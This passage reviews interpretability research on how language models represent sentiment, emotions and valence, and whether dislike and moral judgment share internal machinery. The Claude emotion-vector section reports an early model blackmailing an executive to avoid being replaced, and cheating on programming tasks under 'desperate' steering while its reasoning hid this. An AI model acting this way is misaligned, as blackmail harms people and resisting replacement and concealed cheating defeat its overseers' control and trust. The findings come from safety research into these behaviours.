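Later work confirmed that the direction exists in newer models but found that it covers only part of the difference between positive and negative text. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to describe 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time. Each event had a good and a bad version, written in four tones and for four audiences. The researchers computed one shared sentiment direction from most of the events and checked it on others. They also averaged the difference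 between the models' representations of good and bad versions, once over the texts that varied in tone and once over those that varied in audience. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, both averages pointed almost the same way as the shared direction, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. But in a single pair of texts, the shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

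Some of the rest is presumably different wording, but part depends on tone and audience. The researchers could make Llama's formal sentences casual by steering along the tone part. Across all the tone changes, 98.7% of the outputs kept the good or bad outcome. Tigges and colleagues had suspected that their direction might split into more specific ones. Neither team tested whether "I hated the film" and "the film is terrible" differ in this way.

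Comparisons with random directions can also mislead if the two removals change the hidden states by different amounts. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed the directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen models. The models' accuracy at labelling tweets as positive or negative fell by 9.3 and 9.7 percentage points, compared with less than one point when the team removed random directions. But removing the emotion directions changed the hidden states 6 and 23 times as much as removing random ones. When the team made the changes equal in size, the extra loss from removing the emotion directions was only 2.4 and 1.1 points. On film reviews it was 0.7 and 0.6 points, too little to rule out chance after a correction for the number of tests.

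The random directions in the Tigges study probably also changed the hidden states less than the sentiment direction did, so the study's figures may exaggerate how much the sentiment direction differs from a random one.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic's study of emotion concepts used a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who feels that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its hidden states from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. To get each emotion's vector, they subtracted the average over all the emotions from that emotion's average, and removed the main directions along which hidden states vary in emotionally neutral text.

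The vectors respond to more than emotion words. In one test, a user reported taking a dose of a common painkiller. As the researchers raised the stated dose to a dangerous level, changing only the number, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The researchers asked the model which activity it preferred in every possible pair from a list of 64. They turned the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. An activity's score had a correlation of 0.71 with how active the "blissful" vector was while the model read about it, and of −0.74 with how active the "hostile" vector was.

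The researchers then steered the model by adding emotion vectors at the words for only half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would then win about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that better predicted the model's preferences also tended to change them more when added, with a correlation of 0.85.

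This is good evidence that Claude uses emotion concepts when it compares options. But the model only named the option it preferred, without carrying it out, so the test measures stated preferences more than behavior.

Other experiments tested how steering affects behaviour. An early, unreleased version of the model played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of these scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Moderate steering with "anger" also raised it, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret for blackmail.

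On programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, steering the model toward "desperate" made it cheat more, and steering it toward "calm" made it cheat less. The model steered toward "desperate" sometimes reasoned calmly and methodically as it cheated, so its text showed no sign of the cause.

### Whose emotion it is

The researchers found these vectors using stories about invented characters, but the same vectors also affect the Assistant's behavior. An active "afraid" vector could therefore reflect fear in a character, the user or the Assistant.

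To separate the user's emotion from the Assistant's, Anthropic wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express, such as a complaint about a useless answer. It measured how active the emotion vectors were at the end of each message and again just before the reply. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.11. The values just before the reply predicted the emotion in the reply better, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.59 for the earlier values. In all eight cases, the "loving" vector was more active just before the reply, whatever the user seemed to feel.

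Anthropic concludes that the vectors are "local", meaning they represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text. While Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to tracking the Assistant's. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was active when the model read the executive's panicked emails and again when it decided what to do.

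The vectors don't keep a lasting record of anyone's mood. To track who feels what, the model has to attend to earlier parts of the text, much as Pythia attended to the commas. These results fit the idea that the Assistant is another character, and that the model uses the same emotion concepts for it as for everyone else.

### Pain, pleasure and a single word

A vector's effect on behaviour can be much weaker than a probe's accuracy suggests. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Gemma-2-9B play a simple game in which it chooses 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points. The model is told to score as many points as possible. In some prompts, choosing 3 also causes "a momentary feeling of pain", and in others, choosing 2 brings pleasure.

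The model always chose 3 when there was no pain or pleasure, but almost never did when there was pain of any intensity. It gave up a point for pleasure in 98% of its valid answers when the prompt rated the pleasure from 1 to 10, but in only 0.25% when the prompt described the pleasure in words, up to "exhilarating". If the model were weighing pleasure against points, its choices shouldn't depend so heavily on the prompt's format.

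Probes perfectly distinguished the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts starting in the first two layers, probably by recognizing the words themselves. Both kinds of prompt follow the same format, so the word "pain" or "pleasure" is enough to tell them apart. The early layers only have to pass that information to the end of the prompt, where the researchers took their measurements.

Bianco and Shiller compared the probes with a classifier that only counts words and word pairs. The probes had an AUROC of 1. The classifier's was 0.259, which is worse than guessing, and would be 0.741 with its answers reversed. But counting words should also be enough to separate these prompts perfectly, so the classifier's low score is more likely due to a fault in the comparison than to extra information in the hidden states.

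The researchers also tested each probe on the same prompts they had trained it on. With only 18 levels of pain and 18 of pleasure, the probes could have memorized the answers.

The interventions had small effects. Before steering, the logit for "2" was 1.25 above the logit for "3", which makes "2" about 78% likely if those are the only options. Steering at layer 15 from pain towards pleasure raised this to 90% at the highest strength, and steering the other way lowered it to 42%. Weak steering had almost no effect, and steering at layer 13 had the opposite of the intended effect. Replacing the hidden state at layer 15 with the average for pain or for pleasure changed nothing, and ablating the direction there lowered the logit difference by only 0.125.

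The word "pain" clearly affects the model's choice, so something inside the model must connect the two. The connection may be spread over many parts, or lie in the 26 of the model's 42 layers that the study didn't examine. The direction found by the perfectly accurate probes seems to have only a small effect on the choice.

### Valence that isn't in the text

Steering usually changes what a model writes, and the model then reads its own words. If it writes gloomily about a place and later avoids it, it may just be responding to the gloomy text. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment to rule this out. They computed a valence direction from short passages that depict states such as contentment and dread, and then proceeded as follows:

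1. Without steering, the model describes two meaningless places, such as "Zone W6" and "Zone H0", six times each.
2. The researchers run the finished conversation through the model again and add the valence direction to the hidden states, but only during the parts about W6.
3. They switch steering off and ask in which zone the model wants to continue.

While a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every word in a *KV cache* and consults them when it writes. The visible text is the same with and without steering, so only the cache can carry the effect. Berg and Kaiser measured the choice as

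m = log p(W6) − log p(H0)

and compared m with and without steering. In one conversation, positive steering raised m from 1.78 to 3.53, which changed the odds in favour of W6 from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1.

In five of the seven models tested, more positive steering reliably made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. When the researchers asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed, as expected. On a measure that combines the two questions, the valence direction had a stronger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models. The evidence is weaker for the other two models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. In Qwen3-32B the effect came entirely from the "avoid" question, and in Gemma-3-27B it shrank at the highest steering strengths.

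Random directions may not represent anything in a model, so Berg and Kaiser also tried meaningful ones, such as indoor versus outdoor. In the five models with a clear effect, these directions changed the choice less than the valence direction did. In most of the models, the effect appeared even when the conversation only named each zone, without describing it, and the replies were empty.

The researchers then rewrote the conversation in three models so that a person called Maya visited the zones. Steering during her visits affected the model's own choice about as much as steering during the model's own visits, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99. Other wordings of the question gave ratios between 0.64 and 1.22, and steering during the model's own visits did not consistently have a larger effect. The steering also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone.

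The valence had therefore become a property of the place, regardless of who had been there. The same step leads from "I was terrified of the dog" to "The dog was terrifying". But here the researchers supplied the valence themselves, and no one in the text reported a feeling. The effect also lasts only as long as the conversation, because steering doesn't change the model's parameters.

### What preference training adds

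OLMo-2-32B is an open model whose developers also released versions from earlier stages of its training. Berg and Kaiser gave four of these versions the same conversations, which the finished model had written under steering. They measured how much the visible text affected the choice and how much the cache added to that effect.

Both effects were small in the base model. They grew somewhat when the developers fine-tuned the model on example replies, then sharply during direct preference optimization. But the valence direction hardly changed. Berg and Kaiser computed it separately for each version, and every pair of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.995.

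Pretraining thus gave the model a representation of good and bad, and preference training taught the model to use that representation when making choices. Berg and Kaiser suggest that the model learned to associate positive valence with the preferred answers. Anthropic similarly found that Claude's emotion vectors came from pretraining and that post-training changed how active they are, for example by making "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less active.

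This matters for any claim that models absorb attitudes in pretraining, because even a clear valence direction in a base model doesn't show that the model would use it to make choices. For example, reports from walkers frightened by dogs might give "dog" a negative valence in pretraining, but the Assistant might start avoiding dogs only after preference training that never mentions them. Researchers who tested only the base model would then miss an effect of the pretraining text, and those who tested only the finished assistant might attribute the avoidance to the wrong stage of training.

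However, the result comes from a single family of models, and the test may be unfair to base models. Nobody has trained them to answer questions about what they want, so they may have no settled character to make the choices. Base models such as GPT-2 and Pythia do use valence to make predictions about other people. For example, Pythia used John's hatred of parties to predict how he would feel about the gala.

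## Whether dislike and moral disapproval share the same machinery

"I can't stand that dog" reports a dislike, while "It is wrong to keep that dog" is a moral judgment. If a model uses separate parts for the two, it could learn from thousands of frightened walkers' accounts that dogs are unpleasant without becoming more likely to condemn their owners. If it uses the same parts for both, a dislike learned from text could also affect its moral judgments.

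Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment. Elliot Turiel (1983) treats morality as a separate domain, because people regard moral wrongs as more serious than breaches of convention, and as wrong even if an authority allows them. Jonathan Haidt (2001) argues that moral judgments mostly come from quick, emotional intuitions and people find their reasons afterwards.

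Researchers can look directly inside a language model for the parts that handle dislike and moral disapproval, but they need careful controls. For example, the direction that Schramowski's team found between right and wrong actions could partly reflect ordinary valence rather than moral judgment.

### Moral pairs and their controls

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) built such controls for 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Half are base models. A typical prompt is "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which the model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". A part of the model that affects this answer could be responding to the moral content, to the fact that someone's conduct is being judged, or just to the word "morally".

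To tell these apart, the researchers wrote *minimal pairs*, in which a better and a worse phrase differ by only a few words. Some pairs involve a moral standard, some involve prudence, manners, taste or evidence, and some describe things without judging anyone's conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or after a drought. Five annotators, who didn't know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 on which at least four annotators chose the intended better phrase and the intended type of standard. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3 for how moral the difference was, and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

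Each main prompt began with two example sentences, one calling a sunny day good and one calling a flat tire bad. The phrase came next, followed by "is morally" or "is". The model's score S was the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus the total probability of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong" and "bad".

The researchers patched the output of one attention head at a time from the better phrase into the worse one. The resulting change in S is that head's effect, e. They then divided each effect by the total for the pair:

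share of head h = |eₕ| / (sum of |e| over all heads).

Suppose the effects of all the heads add up to 0.50 on a moral pair and 0.30 on a pair about manners. If ten of those heads contribute 0.10 on the moral pair and 0.06 on the manners pair, they account for 20% of the total effect on each pair.

Comparing the effects without this step would be misleading. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on an earlier set of moral pairs than on neutral descriptions, but mainly because that set produced larger effects in nearly every head.

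The main test used the ten heads in each model whose effects on those earlier moral pairs most exceeded their effects on neutral descriptions. If any heads specialize in morality, this search should have had a good chance of finding them.

### The same heads for every norm

The ten heads had the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. Averaged over the models, the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Liga and colleagues had decided in advance to treat anything between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful difference. The result also held for each kind of norm separately:

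| Standard | Example, better / worse | Moral share ÷ share for this standard, with "morally" | The same, without "morally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudence | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Manners | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Taste | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic | 0.99 | 0.91 |

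The researchers also removed the ten heads by replacing their outputs with averages. In the typical model, this reduced the preference for the better phrase by 23% in moral pairs with the word "morally" and by 18% in those without it. For the other norms, the reductions were 28% and 21%. Removing ten random heads reduced the preference by about 1%.

To check that the heads matter beyond these short phrases, the team used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a public set of moral test questions. The narrator trains an enormous dog to shake hands in one acceptable scenario and smothers a crying baby in an unacceptable one. Removing the ten heads shrank the gap between the scores of acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt, while removing random heads shrank it by 1 to 3%. The ten heads are only part of the machinery, because the models still ranked most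 scenarios correctly without them. With one prompt, the AUROC fell only from 0.90 to 0.86.

The evidence is weaker for choices. When the models picked between "Option A" and "Option B", with no word such as "good" in the question or the answer, removing the heads reduced the preference on moral pairs by 24%. But removing them had a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. In the other models, the heads may matter mostly for choosing evaluative words. A shared dislike could then change how a model describes things without much affecting what it picks.

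The study also uses "taste" narrowly, to mean how well someone designs, makes or performs something, which Martin and White would call appreciation. The pairs include no statements like "I hate hedges", so the comparison doesn't directly cover personal dislike.

### Good and bad luck

The study comes closest to ordinary feelings in a set of 58 pairs where something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing the raffle at a village fair. These pairs don't involve judging anyone's conduct, since losing a raffle isn't a failing.

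Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the ten heads had the same share of the effect on pairs about good and bad luck as on pairs about norms (a ratio of 1.00). Their share was 1.22 times as large as on pairs about things, such as the taste of strawberries. With "morally" in the prompt, their share on the luck pairs was about halfway between their shares on norms and on things. So the heads seem to respond to whether something is good or bad in general, and somewhat more strongly when a person is involved.

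People often convey their feelings by describing what happened to them, as Reed's team found with blogs, so this result matters for emotional reports. It suggests that a model evaluates someone's bad luck with some of the same heads it uses to judge a theft. However, three language models checked these pairs instead of the human annotators, and the researchers added the pairs after seeing the main results.

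### Knowing which standard applies

A model can use the same heads for every norm and still identify which norm applies. When Liga and colleagues ended the prompt with "is a matter of" and gave five examples, every model chose the same norm as the annotators, from five options, in 81 to 92% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

This information has a small effect on moral verdicts. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers found the direction in the hidden states that makes moral words such as "ethics" more likely. Removing this direction, or swapping it for the one for another standard, weakened the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. The preference in other pairs weakened less or did not change.

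The models' answers also depend on who is put in danger. The team wrote 23 sets of matched pairs in which a careless act endangers either the person who does it or somebody else, such as driving off without fastening your own seatbelt or your child's. Across 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models judged the danger to others significantly more harshly in 11 and significantly less harshly in none. Moral judgment is therefore partly distinct from dislike, even though the two share much of their processing.

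Other researchers put more weight on the differences. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) started from Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They found a separate direction for each concern in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using breaches of social convention as one of the comparisons. The directions also matched people's labels for Reddit posts, and steering along them changed the models' moral answers predictably. Base models already had this structure, so it comes from pretraining, although post-training altered parts of it.

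Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral concerns on three base models. The probe directions were distinct but overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for non-moral concepts treated the same way. It is still unclear whether the overlap is about morality, because moral sentences also tend to be more emotional than the neutral control sentences. If the overlap does reflect emotion, it could be part of what feelings and moral judgments share in these models.

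These findings are consistent with the shared heads. A separate direction for loyalty shows that the model represents betrayal and cruelty differently, but the same heads could still use both representations to produce a judgment of good or bad.

### Good, true and yes

A different method also provides evidence for shared machinery. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked a Qwen model whether it supported or opposed 175 statements on topics such as abortion. In one middle layer, the main direction of variation in the model's hidden states correlated at 0.89 with its decisions. Steering along this direction also changed whether the model labelled news headlines as positive or negative. The same steering shifted the model's preference between "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana".

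The same direction also tracked facts. When the model judged statements about alphabetical order, such as that "a" comes before "b", positions along this direction correlated at 0.995 with positions along a true–false direction.

The direction may therefore represent something simpler than good and bad, such as whether the model is about to agree. Agreement would also explain why one direction works for abortion, headlines and the alphabet. But the direction does more than switch the final answer between "yes" and "no", because steering also changed the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. For example, the model defended the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary by writing that "i" comes before "h".

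The scores in Liga's study could have a related weakness, since they depend on positive and negative words. Part of the overlap between moral disapproval and a bad review may be the final step of choosing a negative word, and sharing that step wouldn't by itself let a dislike spread from one to the other.

### Moral value in ratings of grammar and price

If different kinds of evaluation share machinery, they might interfere with each other. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with 17 actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine. They wrote each action in four versions with increasingly bad grammar, so moral and grammatical quality varied independently. People judged the two separately, with a correlation of only 0.05 between their moral and grammatical ratings of the 68 sentences.

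Many models didn't judge grammar separately from morality. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water with retirement savings.

In a second set of 68 sentences, the researchers mentioned an unrelated object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on the nurse's wrist during the kidney donation, and asked models to rate its economic value. The table shows how closely some models' ratings followed people's moral ratings of the actions, and how closely the economic ratings followed real prices.

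| Model | Grammar ratings and moral value | Economic ratings and moral value | Economic ratings and real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

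Not every model shows the leak into grammar. Qwen3 32B, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite stayed close to the human figure of 0.05, and Cho and colleagues found no such leak in the behaviour of closed models generally. The leak doesn't simply shrink as models get larger, since Qwen2.5 72B has it and the much smaller Qwen3 32B doesn't.

The economic ratings are harder to interpret because the models had to rate the economic value of a whole sentence, so some may have rated the kidney donation instead of the watch. The researchers compared the answers with shop prices but didn't put the same question to people, who might also have found it confusing.

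To test whether moral information causes the leak, the team changed the models' hidden states along a direction for moral value. Ordinary ablation gave unreliable results, so they reversed each hidden state's position on the direction instead:

h′ = h − 2(h · v)v.

In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, this brought the grammar ratings closer to people's. It also raised the correlation between the economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55, though that figure comes from the best layer. Similar changes worked in a Gemma and a Mistral model. The moral information had therefore been interfering with the other judgments, although reversing it is a bigger change than removing it.

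Moral evaluations influenced non-moral ones, but the reverse would have to happen for a dislike to affect moral verdicts. Bad grammar and cheap watches had almost no effect on the models' moral ratings, which had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with people's. But the actions in this test were mostly extreme, and there is more room for influence in milder cases. A spelling mistake is unlikely to make anyone doubt that selling fake cancer medicine is wrong.

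### A stated feeling and a moral verdict

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing ones on which opinions differ. They had GPT-5.1 add a feeling to each. In one example, the narrator buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter, either "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

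Positive feelings raised the average rating in six of the seven models, and negative feelings lowered it in five. The effect was largest in Qwen-3-8B, at +1.21 and −1.15 points. In GPT-5.1 it was only +0.12 and −0.24, and in Gemini-3-Flash both kinds of feeling lowered the rating slightly. But when four people rated 100 of the situations, both kinds of feeling raised their average rating, by 0.20 for positive feelings and 0.25 for negative ones.

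A reported feeling can therefore shift the moral verdict on the same act, at least in smaller models. Remorse made an act more acceptable, although it is an unpleasant feeling, and relief made it less acceptable, so the models weren't just adding up pleasant and unpleasant words. Both effects make sense if the feeling is evidence about the narrator, because remorse suggests that they recognize a wrong and relief can suggest that they expected to be caught. Some of the added phrases also state a motive, such as acting "out of" anger, which can reasonably affect a moral judgment.

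In all these examples, the person who acts is the one who has the feeling. A better test of whether dislike carries over into moral disapproval would use a bystander's feeling, as in "My neighbour can't stand my dog". The neighbour's dislike is little evidence that keeping the dog is wrong, so a harsher moral judgment of keeping it would be harder to justify as a sensible reading of the situation.

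### How a dislike could spread

Suppose a model has read many reports from people who were terrified of dogs, and the word "dog" has taken on a negative tone. That tone could affect the model's moral verdict on keeping dogs only if the attention heads that produce the verdict respond to it. Liga's team found that these heads do attend to the words that differ between the two phrases in a pair, and that they process moral and other pairs in much the same way. But the differences in those pairs come from established meanings, such as that of "mocking". Nobody has shown that the heads also respond to a tone that a word has recently acquired from reports of feelings.

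Dislike and moral disapproval might not share the same machinery, even if a model uses the same attention heads for both, because those heads can receive different information for each judgment. Many people write that they hate Brussels sprouts, but hardly anyone writes that eating them is wrong, and a model that predicts text well has to learn both facts. The shared heads could use information about disgust when the question is about flavour and information about harm when it is about morals.

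Finding shared machinery also doesn't show how it developed. Liga's team found it in base models, so pretraining is enough to produce it, but pretraining text contains many verdicts as well as reports of feelings. Cho and colleagues suspect that the word "good" is partly responsible, because people use it for deeds, meals and sentences. A model could learn to link these uses from verdicts alone.

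An experiment could separate these possibilities by training a model on text in which people say they fear dogs, then testing how it completes "Keeping a dog is" and "Keeping a dog is morally". If only the first completion became more negative, the training would have changed the model's general judgment of keeping dogs but not its moral judgment. If both did, researchers would still need to compare the model with one trained on text that calls dogs bad without mentioning fear, to find out whether the feeling mattered.

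## Training a model only on first-person reactions

Someone whose first thought about a late bus is "I must have read the timetable wrong again" reveals how they see themselves without stating it. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on a few hundred short reactions like this and measured how far the belief behind them spread. The experiment tests whether a model that learns only people's reactions also learns the judgment that produces them, which in this case is the speaker's judgment of themselves.

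### Six beliefs about the self

The design follows a theory by the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a person's core belief about themselves, such as that they are worthless or incapable, shapes their immediate thoughts, how they cope, what they notice and how they explain events. If something similar is true of language models, training one on immediate thoughts should change the rest as well.

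Wu's team used three negative beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their opposites. They paired 173 everyday situations, adapted from a psychiatrist's cases, with questions such as "What went through your mind?" GPT-4o wrote a short reply from the point of view of each belief and from a neutral one, which gave 343 replies per belief. A filter rejected replies that labelled the belief or explained the speaker's thinking, and at most 1.2% of the replies still contained words that name a belief.

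The researchers fine-tuned ten open models separately on each belief. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The situations and questions stayed the same, so only the replies differed. The researchers prompted the model to speak as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor.

Clinicians wrote the test. Each of its 96 situations has a question and six possible replies, one for each belief. Nine clinical raters who didn't know the intended answers matched 79.5% of the replies to the right belief, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The researchers also gave a shorter Chinese version to 515 adults. Those who scored above the usual cut-off for depression chose a negative reply 36.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the others.

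### Scoring a choice

The models don't write anything in this test. For each of the six replies r, the researchers compute how probable the model finds it after the situation and question c, averaged over the reply's |r| tokens:

score(r) = (1 / |r|) × sum over t of log p(rₜ | c, r₁ … rₜ₋₁).

The reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice. In one invented item, you explain a recipe to a friend, the cake fails, and the question is why. The model is then trained on reactions from someone who feels incapable.

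| Reply | Belief | Tokens | Total log probability before training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I never explain things properly. | Incapable | 6 | −18.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| He didn't care enough to listen to me. | Unlovable | 10 | −32.0 | −3.2 | −2.5 |
| I only ever spoil people's day. | Worthless | 8 | −27.2 | −3.4 | −2.6 |
| My instructions were clear, so it was probably the oven. | Capable | 12 | −32.4 | −2.7 | −2.8 |
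| He was laughing with me too much to watch the clock. | Lovable | 12 | −37.2 | −3.1 | −3.0 |
| It was kind of me to help, whatever happened to the cake. | Worthy | 14 | −46.2 | −3.3 | −3.1 |

The model chooses the "capable" reply before training and the "incapable" one afterwards. Without the division by length, the model would have chosen the "incapable" reply even before training, because it is the shortest. The *shift* is the percentage of items on which the model chooses the trained belief after training, minus the percentage before training.

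### How far the belief spread

The test covers eight levels of Beck's theory, with 12 items each. Wu's team left three levels out of the main analysis. They excluded immediate thoughts because all the training replies were of that kind, and two others because some training questions could also prompt the speaker to name a feeling or respond to contrary evidence. On the remaining five levels, the trained belief became more common in every model.

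| Level | What the question asks about | Average shift over the ten models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate thoughts (trained) | What went through the speaker's mind | 22 |
| Core beliefs | What the speaker is like in general | 25 |
| Rules for living | What follows if something happens | 25 |
| Coping | What the speaker does | 14 |
| Attention and memory | What the speaker notices or remembers | 16 |
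| Explanations | Why the event happened | 19 |

Averaged over the five untrained levels, the trained belief's share of the choices rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, an increase of 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points depending on the model. The models still chose other beliefs more than half the time. The speaker's actions changed less than the speaker's self-descriptions.

The models didn't always pick up quite the right belief. Training on "unlovable" reactions raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and choices of "unlovable" by only 9.5. The clinicians also confused these two more often than any other pair of negative beliefs.

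### Simpler explanations

Any fine-tuning can change a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the neutral replies. In all three, each belief was more common after training on it than after training on the neutral replies. The neutral replies alone raised choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points, apparently because talking like an ordinary person makes a model sound fairly content with itself.

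Repeating learned phrases seems to explain only part of the shift. None of the 576 test replies appeared word for word in the training data, and only 1.7% shared five consecutive words with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 39 points on the third of items whose matching reply, relative to the other replies, most resembled the training data, and 15 points on the third with the least resemblance.

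The belief doesn't depend on a few training sentences that nearly state it. Two language models rated how easily a reader could infer the belief from each training reply, and the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on either the more revealing half or the less revealing half. The shift was 21.7 points with the more revealing half and 17.4 points with the other, though even the less revealing replies contained some clues.

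The most important alternative explanation is a general shift toward positive or negative replies. A model that had only become more negative would choose all three negative beliefs more often, by the same amount. Wu's team tested how well different descriptions of the change predicted the results for a model they had left out. Whether a reply was positive or negative explained 30% of the variance. Adding whether it expressed the trained belief raised this to 40%, and also adding whether it expressed the exact opposite belief raised it to 42%. The data are noisy, with a reliability of about 0.66, so even a perfect description would have explained well below 100%.

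General tone therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the change. The third part of the description is topic. After training on "incapable" reactions, "capable" replies rose relative to other positive replies, as if the model had become more likely to mention competence, whether positively or negatively.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also make it broadly harmful, which is called *emergent misalignment*, but the belief-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers at most 0.1% of the time.

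### Whose reaction it is

The part of the experiment most closely related to grammar compared four ways of presenting the same reactions. The model either gave them as its own replies or read them as the thoughts of someone called Sam, as entries in its own thought record (a kind of diary used in therapy), or as examples on a therapy worksheet. The table shows the shift at the levels not used in training.

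| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reply | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Sam's thought | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Worksheet example | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The models learned to predict the text about equally well in all four cases, so the differences don't come from how much they learned. The first-person thought record had a smaller effect than the report about Sam in all three models, the opposite of what would be expected if grammatical person were decisive. Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether the model produces the reaction as its own reply. However, the four versions also differ in format. A thought record looks like a filled-in form, and a model may treat forms differently from conversation.

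Pretraining text is mostly written by other people and contains no replies by the Assistant, so the result for Sam is probably the most relevant one for pretraining. It was 75 to 81% as large as the result for the model's own replies. But these models had already been through post-training and had their own voice, which a model in early pretraining doesn't have.

The researchers then rewrote the test to ask about Sam. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgments of Sam more than their judgments of themselves, and models trained on their own replies did the reverse, but the difference was only 2 to 4 points. Judgments of Jordan, a person who appears nowhere in the training data, moved about as much as the others. If the models had learned only to model the speaker, only their judgments of Sam would have changed. They learned something closer to a view of people in general. Similarly,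 in Berg and Kaiser's experiment, steering during Maya's visits to a zone changed what models predicted for Sam.

Everyone in the training data shared one belief, whereas real text comes from people who disagree. Wu's team therefore replaced 20 to 80% of the replies in Llama-3.1-8B's training data with neutral replies or with replies expressing the other two negative beliefs. The more replies they replaced with neutral ones, the less the model favoured the target belief over the other negative beliefs. Replies expressing those other beliefs reduced this preference by an average of 6.2 points more than neutral replies did. By analogy, text from cheerful dog owners might weaken the effect of text from frightened walkers more than the same amount of text about something else would.

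### A direction for a belief

The researchers also looked for the belief in the models' hidden states. Using only the 12 test items about immediate thoughts, they measured how training on each belief had changed these states and averaged the changes to get a direction. They then added the direction to the original model.

They tried nine settings per model, which differed in the layer they steered and how strongly. Steering along a single direction moved choices at the other levels towards the right belief in seven of the nine settings for Llama-3.1-8B, and in five each for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At best, steering produced 30 to 60% of the shift that training did. A single direction therefore carries part of the belief from one level to the others. Some of its effect may be specific to the test's format, because the researchers estimated the direction from items in that same format.

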